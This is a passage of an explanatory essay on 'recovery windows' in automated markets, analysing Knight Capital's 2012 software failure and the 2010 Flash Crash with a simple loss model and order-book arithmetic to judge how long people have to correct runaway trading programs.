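# Knight Capital and flash crashes as evidence on recovery windows in automated markets

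## What a recovery window is and how automated trading works

In automated trading, computer programs send orders to buy and sell shares, currencies and other assets, and no person approves each order. Many of these programs have no goals of their own. They follow fixed rules or fill an order that somebody assigned, and they do not try to keep running. Such a program does not work against a person who wants to switch it off, but its failures can still get far out of hand if that person acts too late. Official investigators have reconstructed three market failures in detail, and these are evidence on whether people will have time to correct such software when it fails.

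On 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash, a program was selling a very large order of E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index) when their price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23 (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*, 2010). On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market over about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. On 7 October 2016 the pound fell by around 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and quickly regained much of the loss. A group of central banks examined the episode for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017).

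### Recovery window and correction time

A recovery window is the time from the first usable sign of a failure until people can no longer prevent or undo its harm. A sign is usable if somebody in a position to act could have read it correctly at the time. A warning e-mail therefore counts even if nobody opens it, but a pattern that only an expert could find in the logs a month later does not. Identifying the first usable sign takes judgement, so two careful people could date the start of the same window differently, one from an odd message before the market opened and the other from the first bad trade.

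When the window closes depends on the kind of harm and the rules of the market. If an exchange will cancel a mistaken trade until the evening, the window for that trade stays open until then. Otherwise, it may close within a fraction of a second.

Correction time is the time people need to notice a failure, find its cause, decide what to do and do it. People can correct the failure in time only if correction time is shorter than the recovery window, with both measured from the same first sign. Noticing depends on whether anyone is watching and whether the screen shows the right thing. Finding the cause has no natural limit, and in a large system it can take minutes or days. Deciding requires someone with the authority to accept the consequences of stopping. For example, a broker that disconnects itself from the market also stops its customers' valid orders. Acting may only require pressing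 a button, but a wrong action can add to the damage.

People do not always have to go through all four. If a firm has decided beforehand when to disconnect a misbehaving system, its staff can stop the system first and look for the cause later.

### A simple model of the loss

To a first approximation, the loss from a runaway program is the rate of damage multiplied by the correction time:

loss ≈ rate of damage × correction time

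Suppose a trading program loses its owner 1 million dollars a minute. The loss is about 3 million dollars if staff stop it after 3 minutes and about 30 million if they stop it after 30. In the 30-minute case, staff might take 5 minutes to notice the problem, 20 to find the cause, 4 to decide what to do and 1 to act. A faster off switch would save less than 1 million dollars, whereas a standing instruction to disconnect before looking for the cause would save about 20 million.

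The same arithmetic gives the length of the window. If the owner can lose 20 million dollars before going out of business, and the first sign appears as the losses begin, the window for saving the firm is 20 minutes at a loss of 1 million dollars a minute. If the program trades ten times as fast and loses 10 million dollars a minute, the window shrinks to 2 minutes, but the staff still need the same amount of time to read a screen and telephone a colleague. In its order on Knight, the SEC warned that without proper controls the speed of automated order entry "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

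The model is crude in several ways that matter for the real cases. Its worst fault is that it assumes a constant rate of loss. Damage can speed up, for instance because falling prices set off more selling. If the invented program's losses start at 1 million dollars a minute and the rate doubles every ten minutes, the total after T minutes is about 14.4 × (2^(T/10) − 1) million dollars. Judging the danger from the first few minutes would then be badly misleading, because the total is 3.3 million after 3 minutes, close to the 3 million at a constant rate, but 101 million after 30 minutes instead of 30 million.

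Damage can also level off without intervention. A program with a fixed number of shares to sell stops when it has sold them. If the hypothetical program had only ten minutes' worth of shares, the loss would stay at 10 million dollars whether or not anyone stepped in during minute 30, though an observer might still credit an intervention with stopping it.

Stopping the program does not always stop the loss. By then the firm may hold shares it never meant to buy, and its final loss depends on the price at which it sells them, which is how Knight's loss arose. If the price moves back towards its earlier level before the firm sells, part of the loss disappears. This is called a rebound, and it differs from the recovery of money, because an investor who sold at the bottom gets nothing back when the price rises afterwards. Since a sale at too low a price benefits the buyer, a loss has to be identified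 as the firm's, its customers', or that of strangers who happened to be trading at the wrong moment.

"People corrected it" can therefore describe three different outcomes. People may prevent the harm, as when the invented firm's staff spot a warning before the market opens, keep the program offline and lose nothing. They may stop the harm while it is growing. A halt after 3 minutes prevents the next 27 million dollars of losses but does not recover the first 3 million, so whether it counts as correction in time depends on how much loss one was prepared to accept. Or they may undo the harm afterwards by cancelling trades, though this hurts anyone who had relied on them. After the pound fell in 2016, some parties cancelled trades or changed the prices. The BIS notes that they often did so under private agreements or particular contract terms, because the currency market has no single method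 for determining how low the price went.

### The order book

CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, describes an algorithm as any process with predetermined steps for accomplishing a task. A trading algorithm is a program that follows such steps to decide when and where to send orders to a market, and how large they should be.

Those orders arrive at an order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders on a trading venue, with their prices and sizes. Every trade matches a waiting order with an incoming one that accepts its price. Traders call the incoming order "aggressive". It uses up orders in the book, while waiting orders add to the book. The E-mini's platform fills the order with the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest one. Kirilenko and colleagues add that the public can see the prices and sizes of waiting orders up to ten price steps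 either side of the last trade, but cannot see who placed them. A trader watching a wave of selling therefore has no direct way to tell whether it comes from a bank with bad news or a broken program.

Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell without moving the price far. *Market Structure Matters* (2021), a note from SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, defines it in nearly the same way. In an invented example of what happens without liquidity, somebody wants to sell 1,000 shares at once and will take any price. The table gives the orders of waiting buyers in two versions of the same order book.

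| Price buyers will pay | Shares wanted, many buyers waiting | Shares wanted, few buyers waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 600 | 100 |
| $9.99 | 500 | 100 |
| $9.90 | 800 | 300 |
| $9.50 | 1,000 | 500 |

With many buyers waiting, the seller gets $10.00 for 600 shares and $9.99 for the other 400. The price moves by one cent, and the average is just under $10.00. With few buyers waiting, the same order uses up all the buy orders. The seller gets $10.00 for 100 shares, $9.99 for 100, $9.90 for 300 and $9.50 for the last 500, a total of $9,719, or about $9.72 a share. The last trade is 5% below the first, though nothing has happened to the company. If new buyers place orders at $9.98 a minute later, the price rebounds almost completely, but the seller is still about $277 worse off than in the first case.

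The BIS used this kind of calculation to measure how badly the sterling market was working. Its "sweep-to-fill cost" is the average gap between the middle price (halfway between the best buying and selling prices) and the prices a trader has to accept to buy or sell a set amount, in this case 5 million pounds. If the cheapest seller in the invented book asks $10.02, the middle price is $10.01, and selling 1,000 shares costs a little over 1 cent a share with many buyers waiting and 29 cents a share with few.

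### Who fills the book, and how trouble spreads

Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference in price. They have no general duty to keep quoting regardless of their losses, and they often stop. The BIS explains that automated market makers first widen the gap between their buying and selling prices when the market becomes turbulent, then stop quoting once they reach a loss limit or receive price data that look wrong. Some base their quotes partly on those of other firms, so one withdrawal can lead to another. An order book can therefore go from many buyers to few within seconds, just when a large seller most needs them.

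High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often and very fast and hold only small positions for short periods. The line between them and market makers is a matter of convention. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every account that traded the E-mini, found 195 accounts that traded heavily but held little, with an average end-of-day position of no more than 5% of the account's daily trading. They labelled the 16 most active high-frequency traders, because there was a large gap in the number of trades between the 16th account and the 17th, and the other 179 market makers. In the three days before the Flash Crash, the 16 made up about 34% of all trading in the contract and the 179 about 10%. On the paper's estimate, the high-frequency traders got rid of half of any holding within about 140 seconds, and probably sooner.

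A high-frequency trader who buys from a large seller will usually resell the contracts within minutes, so a market can have enormous trading volume but few buyers who intend to keep what they buy. Volume is easily mistaken for liquidity, and a program or person that makes this mistake will overestimate how much the market can absorb.

Trouble in one market also spreads to others through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and simultaneously selling the same thing, or an equivalent, where it is more expensive. A futures contract is an agreement on the price of something at a later date, and an E-mini is a futures contract that pays out in cash according to the level of the S&P 500 index, at 50 dollars a point. With the index at 1,000, one contract stands for 50,000 dollars' worth of shares. Suppose a heavy sale pushes the E-mini down to 990 while share prices have not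 moved. An arbitrageur can buy a contract, sell 50,000 dollars' worth of the shares, and earn about 500 dollars when the two prices meet again (ignoring interest, dividends and fees). The purchase pushes the E-mini's price up and the sale pushes share prices down. In normal times this keeps prices in the two markets close together. In a crash it spreads the selling from the Chicago futures market to the share market, even if nobody there knew about the original order.

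Investors use stop-loss orders to limit their losses. A stop-loss order sells automatically once the price falls to a set level (or buys once it rises to one). But this adds selling when prices are already falling, and the order may execute regardless of how many buyers are left. In the thin book above, the price drops to $9.50, which would trigger any stop-loss order at $9.60. Those shares would then sell to the remaining buyers at lower prices. With enough such orders at enough levels, losses grow faster as the price falls, and the simple model of the loss is least accurate in this case.

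Exchanges defend against sudden price moves with trading pauses, which are halts of seconds or minutes that their rules trigger automatically. In 2016 the Chicago exchange's rule stopped trading in sterling futures for ten seconds after a very sharp move within two seconds. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator during the Flash Crash, asked in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to restore order and liquidity. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, arguing that they make traders return together in an orderly reopening instead of racing to sell ahead of one another.

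In the model, a pause lengthens the recovery window by temporarily keeping the damage from growing, while correction time stays the same. A ten-second pause is too short for anyone to diagnose a fault, so any benefit must come mostly from interrupting the selling. It also applies only to the exchange that imposes it and fixes nothing inside a trading firm. A faulty program can start sending orders again as soon as trading resumes, unless someone has switched it off.

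## Knight Capital in 2012 and the time taken to find a fault

Knight Capital's faulty program traded for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, although senior staff could see the damage on a screen from the market's opening. They spent most of that time looking for the cause.

Knight, based in Jersey City, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It traded partly for itself, as a market maker, and partly for customers, including brokers that passed on private investors' orders. The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's settlement order of October 2013. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them, but the firm's own public description of the software failure is consistent with them. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said six weeks after the failure that launching a new trading program had somehow activated other software.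 "In effect, we kicked the beehive," he told a conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012).

### How filled orders kept trading

The fault was in an order router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm and sent smaller "child" orders for the same shares to exchanges and other venues, depending on how much was available there. If a customer wanted to buy 500 shares, for example, the router might send child orders of 100 shares each and add 100 to a running count whenever one traded. It had to stop sending child orders when the count reached 500.

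SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which kept a count of this kind. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers that traded with the market, where an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight wanted the counting function for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps. This left Power Peg without a working count, so if activated it would keep sending child orders after the customer's order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change. The defect did no harm for seven years because no orders reached it.

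In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was preparing its Retail Liquidity Program, a new system for trading the orders of individual investors. The SEC approved the program on 3 July, and the exchange launched it four weeks later, on 1 August. Gandel (2012), in *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*, counted three other changes to the exchange's trading rules on the launch day. Two of the errors that the SEC found behind Knight's failure that day were seven and nine years old, and it did not find that haste was to blame.

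To take part in the program, Knight wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg. It also reused a flag, a marker in an order that determines how the router handles the order. Setting the flag to "yes" had once activated Power Peg, and from 1 August it was supposed to activate the new code. This was safe only if Knight deleted Power Peg from every server, as it intended to do.

SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, on a few servers at a time, and a technician failed to copy it to one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

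When customers' orders for the program arrived on 1 August, the seven servers handled them correctly. The flagged orders that went to the eighth server started Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. In the invented example, the customer receives 500 shares, but the router keeps buying the stock, and Knight owns every further share.

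The runaway trading would not have happened if Knight had deleted the old code in 2003, repaired the count in 2005, chosen a new flag or compared the eight servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server and prevented the event.

### From the first e-mail to the end of trading

The first sign came at about 8:01, when SMARS was processing customer orders for the new program that were meant for pre-market trading. An internal system at Knight sent a group of staff automatic e-mails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The staff had received 97 of them by the 9:30 open. Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not review them on arrival. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

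By the definition of a usable sign, the recovery window opened at 8:01. The SEC took a similar view, calling the e-mails a potential opportunity to find and fix the fault before the open. Somebody at Knight presumably knew that nothing should have been calling Power Peg, though "Power Peg disabled" could pass for a routine notice to anyone who didn't. The messages also arrived on the first day of new code in the same router. For 89 minutes, a technician who followed them up could have repaired one server before the firm lost any money on the 212 orders that later did the damage.

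The market opened at 9:30 and the unwanted trading began. According to the SEC, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account at the opening. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, citing the exchange and unnamed employees, reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that some Knight employees and exchange officials noticed the erratic orders in the first minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. Duncan Niederauer, then the head of the exchange, said that it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) cited unnamed sources who put the exchange's call at about 9:35 and said that Knight's traders and supervisors then had difficulty finding where in their systems the problem was. If this is right, Knight took at most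 about five minutes to notice the problem and spent most of the remaining forty searching for its cause.

Silver-Greenberg and colleagues also compared trading on the exchange that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above the average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third. The gap was widest at 9:58, when volume was six times greater than the average. Volume then fell sharply and was close to the average at 10:15. These figures cover all trading on the exchange, so they are only a rough guide to Knight's activity, but they suggest that the flood of orders was still growing almost half an hour after the first alarm.

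In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Flagged orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too. The SEC did not give a time for the removal, so the volume peak at 9:58 is at most a hint of when it happened.

Restoring the previous version is a common first response when new software malfunctions, and the new code was an obvious suspect on its first day. But the previous version was safe only as long as no order carried the flag. The staff removed the new code but let the flagged orders through, which reproduced the condition of the one faulty server on the other seven. They could hardly have known this without already having found the cause.

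It is not clear who ended the trading. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders, but sources for a report quoted on Slashdot said the exchange had to call Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

### How fast the positions and the loss grew

While handling just 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders and obtained 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order. In its press release, the SEC (2013) gave 4 million as the number of orders, but in the settlement order it gave 4 million as the number of executions. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 stocks, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

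The averages below assume a steady pace over 45 minutes.

| | Total | Average pace (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | 4 million | about 1,500 a second |
| Shares traded | 397 million | about 147,000 a second |
| Unwanted positions, long and short together | $6.65 billion | about $2.5 million a second |
| Eventual loss | over $460 million | about $10 million a minute |

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account that received these positions, counting long and short positions together. At the average pace, the account would have passed that limit in about a second. The pace was probably slower at first, given how trading volume developed, but even at a tenth of the average the account would have passed the limit in about 8 seconds, and at a hundredth in about 80. All of these times are well before the exchange phoned at about 9:35.

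The last row of the table needs more caution. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, put the cost at about $10 million a minute, which conveys the scale fairly, but Knight realised the loss only afterwards, when it got rid of the positions. Its own orders had moved prices against it, pushing them up as it bought and down as it sold short. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. The eventual loss works out at about 7% of the combined positions, which is in line with price moves of this size.

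For the same reason, any estimate of what an earlier stop would have saved is rough. If Knight had disconnected SMARS at 9:35, after five of the 45 minutes, the average pace implies positions of about $740 million and, at 7%, a loss of about $50 million. The true figure would probably have been lower because the pace was slower at the start and smaller positions are easier to sell. A loss of that size would have hurt Knight without threatening its survival, whereas the actual loss nearly put the firm out of business. Knight had reported a cash balance of $365 million at the end of June (Goff, 2012, *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients*). At an average of $10 million a minute, the loss exceeded that sum after about 36 minutes.

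### Why the staff were slow

Knight monitored its risk mainly through a program called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades had taken place. PMON gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the person at the screen had to know each account's limit to recognise a breach. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports on 1 August inaccurate.

The positions were building up in what Knight called the 33 Account, which temporarily held several types of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer order. Power Peg's surplus trades went there because the customers' orders were already complete. Since other sources fed the same account, the staff could see that something was badly wrong but could not quickly work out what the positions were or which system had produced them. A separate account for SMARS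 would have immediately shown them that the positions came from that system.

Automatic controls could also have stopped the program. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders, and it had no firm-wide limit that would stop orders automatically. SMARS had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a comparison would have caught the fault early, because a router that has received an order for 500 shares should not send out orders for 50,000. Knight did cap how far an order's price could be from the market price, at 9.5%, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as the 212 orders did.

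Knight had the technical ability to build an automatic shutdown for SMARS but had not done so. The SEC mentioned in a footnote to its order that the firm already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group, which stopped trading when the strategies exceeded their profit and loss limits.

Without an automatic stop, someone had to decide to disconnect SMARS, and Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

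The delay baffled other traders. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues quoted David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the year before, as saying that even a minute or two would have surprised him. Howard Tai, an analyst at the consultancy Aite Group, said that all the firms he had worked for had an automatic kill switch as a last resort. The SEC described which rules and tools Knight lacked, but not who considered disconnecting, when they did so, or what held them back. We can therefore only infer that a clear rule would have shortened the 45 minutes, but the inference is strong because the staff noticed the problem so early.

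Leaving SMARS connected did not let Knight keep all of its customers' valid orders. The firm told its market-making clients that morning to send their orders for listed shares elsewhere, according to its statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. It used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept generating quotes from that data when the market opened on Monday. This cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, for instance by making it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a list. It did not consider whether other systems might send erroneous orders for other reasons. The SEC criticized Knight for limiting its responses to preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

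Since July 2011 the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset capital limits. Knight's compliance department concluded that the firm satisfied the rule after an assessment that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The assessment did not consider what would happen if SMARS, Knight's order router, malfunctioned. The list was also incomplete, and Knight was still adding systems to it in July 2012, a few weeks before the failure.

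### Which trades stood and who bought the positions

Knight still held $6.65 billion of positions when the program stopped. Cancelling the trades would have been the cheapest way to exit them, but the exchange cancelled very few. The Trade reported that the exchange reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 in six of them. To be cancelled, a trade had to be priced at least 30% above or below the opening price, according to *Latest Market Glitch Shows 'Trading Out of Control'* (2012).

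For Wizzard Software, a tiny company, the exchange cancelled trades at $4.68 and above, which implies an opening price of $3.60. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the shares had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76 that morning. The exchange therefore cancelled sales at $14.76 but let sales at $4.67 stand, although that was almost 30% above the opening price. Of the 37 stocks whose prices had moved by more than 10% on heavy trading by Knight, at least 31 had no cancelled trades.

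The exchange had little room to cancel more trades. In September 2010, four months after the Flash Crash, the SEC had approved trial rules for all exchanges that were meant to set clearer standards and curtail discretion in breaking erroneous trades (Federal Register, 2012). Joyce thought the result was wrong. "If it was an error, you should be able to fix an error," he said at the September conference, and he saw no reason to put a firm at risk because some people in it had made a big mistake. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, disagreed. In an interview in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, she said that "there was not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes and that Knight needed to bear them itself.

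Schapiro had the better argument, at least where the firm could have prevented the failure. Many of the people who traded with Knight had probably acted on their trades within minutes, for example by reselling the shares, and cancelling all the trades would have shifted Knight's loss to them. But Joyce was right that some of them had received a windfall. The SEC found that Knight's trades gave some market participants worse prices than they would otherwise have had and others better ones, but it did not estimate either amount. Knight repeatedly said that its clients were "not negatively affected" by the orders, but that does not cover other people who bought at an inflated price.

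Knight therefore had to sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold short. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced on 2 August that it had traded out of the entire position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. Accounts of how it did so come from unnamed sources. According to *All eyes on Knight Capital Group Inc* (2012), which relays a CNBC report, Knight was reluctant to sell on the open market, and its executives waited until trading ended at 4 p.m. to look for a single buyer. The same account says that Goldman Sachs took the positions in one block late on Wednesday 1 August and charged $440 million for it. Goff's source likewise said that Knight had turned to Goldman on 1 August, and Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that the bank had agreed to buy the shares at a discount. Neither the SEC nor Knight's statement of 2 August named a buyer.

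If the block sale took place as described, Knight had replaced an uncertain loss with a fixed one by the evening of the same day, so it could not benefit if share prices later recovered. The final loss was somewhat higher than $440 million. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* reported a trading loss of $457.6 million and a total of $461.1 million with related costs, so the SEC's figure of over $460 million seems to correspond to the total.

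### Rescue, merger and penalty

The loss exceeded Knight's second-quarter revenue of $289 million, and the firm's shares fell by 75% in two days. Customers began to leave. TD Ameritrade and Scottrade, two large retail brokers, sent their orders elsewhere until Friday 3 August, and the fund company Vanguard was still staying away that day. A market maker depends on other firms' willingness to trade with it and lend to it, and in a notice on the rescue Knight Capital Group (2012) described a "liquidity crisis" that would have threatened its ability to operate. In its quarterly filing, excerpted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the firm acknowledged that there had been substantial doubt about its ability to continue as a going concern.

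Knight and its bankers talked to about 90 potential investors in five days, according to the Times Colonist's *Knight regains market share*. On Monday 6 August a group of firms paid $400 million for preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, at roughly $1.50 each. Knight named the investors as Jefferies, the investment bank that had put the deal together, along with Blackstone, Stephens, Stifel, TD Ameritrade and Getco, a rival trading firm. Knight stayed in business, but the new investors owned about 73% of it once they converted their shares.

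On the same day, Knight had to hand over its role as designated market maker for 524 stocks on the NYSE and 156 on a smaller sister exchange. Getco took over the role for a week, according to The Trade's *Knight to resume NYSE market making after software slip*. The two companies merged on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings.

Accounts differ on how close Knight's regulated business came to breaking the rules on capital. Knight stated in its August filing that its broker-dealer subsidiaries had met their capital requirements at all times. The SEC later listed "significant net capital problems" among the consequences of the failure, without explaining how this fits with Knight's statement.

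The SEC settled with Knight on 16 October 2013, in its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm paid a $12 million penalty, about what it had lost, on average, every 70 seconds of the trading. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed new software, whether firm-wide limits could automatically block orders before they reached the market, and what its staff should do in an incident.

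## The Flash Crash of 2010 and damage from interacting programs

Knight's loss came from a defect in one firm's software. In the official account of the Flash Crash, the main programs followed their owners' rules, and prices collapsed because of how the programs affected one another. That account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. All times below are New York time.

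### An order to sell 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The company owned a large portfolio of shares, and the sale would offset part of its loss if shares kept falling, because a seller of futures gains when the index falls. The regulators did not name the company, but *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed.

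Fears about European government debt had unsettled markets since the morning. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5%. Waiting buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The company was trying to sell about one and a half times that amount (author's calculation). An order that size is not reckless in itself, because new buyers keep arriving, and a seller who spreads it over an afternoon can trade with many of them.

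In the previous 12 months, only two sales of this size or larger had gone through the E-mini market in a single day, and the company had made one of them. That time it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. Staff entered some of the orders by hand and used several algorithms that took price, time and volume into account. On 6 May the company chose a single algorithm, which aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time". It sold everything in about 20 minutes.

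A program that sells 9% of volume will sell 9,000 contracts when 100,000 change hands in a minute, which the market can easily absorb, and will slow to 900 when only 10,000 do. The exchange operator CME Group defended this method in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) as a way of adapting to liquidity. But volume is a poor guide to liquidity when short-term traders are mostly trading with each other.

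### How other programs made the seller sell faster

Some invented volumes show the feedback. Suppose that ordinary trading comes to 20,000 contracts a minute. Suppose also that each contract the program sells passes through several short-term traders before it reaches somebody who wants to keep it, so that it creates k trades in total. Then:

volume this minute = 20,000 + k × contracts the program sells this minute

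contracts the program sells next minute = 0.09 × volume this minute

In its first minute the program sells 9% of 20,000, or 1,800 contracts. The table shows its later sales for three values of k, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Minute | Sold if k = 1 | Sold if k = 5 | Sold if k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,960 | 2,610 | 3,740 |
| 3 | 1,980 | 2,970 | 5,840 |
| 4 | 1,980 | 3,140 | 8,110 |
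| 5 | 1,980 | 3,210 | 10,560 |

If every buyer keeps the contract, the program's selling settles at just under 2,000 contracts a minute. With five trades per contract, it settles at about 3,270. With 12, it never settles, because every 100 contracts the program sells create 1,200 contracts of volume, and the program then sells 9% of that volume, or 108 contracts. It therefore sells more each minute even if nobody else has any new reason to trade. The threshold for this growth is 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11 trades per contract. For a program set to 3% of volume, it would be about 33.

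In the real market, short-term traders do not pass contracts on a fixed number of times, and much of the volume that afternoon had nothing to do with the program. Still, the regulators found the same pattern. As volume rose, the program sent its orders faster, although the buyers who meant to keep their contracts had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier ones. A price limit would have broken the loop by stopping the program from selling below a certain price, whatever the volume.

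### From the steep fall to the five-second pause

High-frequency traders and market makers probably bought the program's first batches. The high-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, near the most they usually held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they aggressively sold about 2,000 of these while trading nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of total volume. They traded about 70 contracts for every one they cut from their holdings. Their selling now competed with the program's for buyers.

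The E-mini lost about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 through 2:44. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold either shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500. Their buying absorbed some of the selling in the E-mini, but SPY also fell by about 3%.

The market then ran short of buyers. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. A program that treats volume as demand and sells 9% of it would respond by selling about 2,430 more contracts (9% of 27,000), though the high-frequency traders had taken on only about 200. By this time, waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

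In a 2011 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues followed the price through the last seconds of the fall.

| Time | E-mini price (index points) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The sell program starts |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00, then 1,062.00 | Few buyers remain |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | The exchange's rule pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back to its level at 2:32 |

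The commonly cited 5.1% fall measures the drop from 2:32 until the price reached 1,070. The full drop from 2:32 to the low works out to 6.4%, and the last six index points took about a second.

The pause came from an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic. Before each trade, the exchange's system checked whether a chain of stop-loss orders was about to push the price more than 6 points up or down. The next trade would have taken the E-mini down 6.5 points, so the system stopped all trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and that trading resumed with an auction like the one at the start of each day. At 2:45:38 the price began to climb steeply. Because the rule had been written in advance, nobody at the exchange had to notice or understand the crash, or decide to stop trading.

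According to the regulators, some of the pressure to sell eased during the pause and more buyers came forward. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin are less sure that the pause alone caused the recovery. They found that reports of some SPY trades were increasingly delayed from about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled late, as the rules required, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. If traders had withdrawn because they could not trust the data, the labels may have helped to bring them back. The researchers call this idea preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery, even if it was not sufficient.

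The sell program kept running after the pause and finished at about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by the low and sold the rest, about 40,000 and more than half of the order, afterwards. Its average pace rose from about 2,600 contracts a minute before the low to about 7,300 after it. Prices were rising by then, but many of the later sales must still have been well below the 2:32 price.

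Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) uses the seller's own trading data. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports their estimate that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million through bad prices, which works out to roughly 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value. The pause at 2:45:28 helped the market, but for minutes afterwards the seller could still have prevented much of its own loss by stopping the program.

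### The second crisis, in individual shares

The E-mini was already recovering when many individual shares began to collapse. At about 2:45, automated systems at many firms that normally supplied liquidity in shares paused themselves because prices had moved beyond limits the firms had set. The pauses were meant to give traders and risk managers time to assess the market before restarting the systems.

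In interviews with regulators, firms said that their staff had then considered whether the price data were wrong, how much the firm had already gained or lost, whether it was near its risk limits and whether its systems could handle the volume. Several firms also feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because prices had fallen in so many kinds of security at once.

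Trading firms also worried that the exchanges might cancel trades afterwards. Suppose a share normally costs $40, and a market maker buys 1,000 at $10 during the crash and resells them at $35 a few minutes later. It seems to have earned $25,000. If the exchange later cancels the purchase but not the sale, the firm has sold 1,000 shares it does not own and must buy them at $40, losing $5,000. The risk of cancellation therefore discouraged the purchases that would have stopped the fall.

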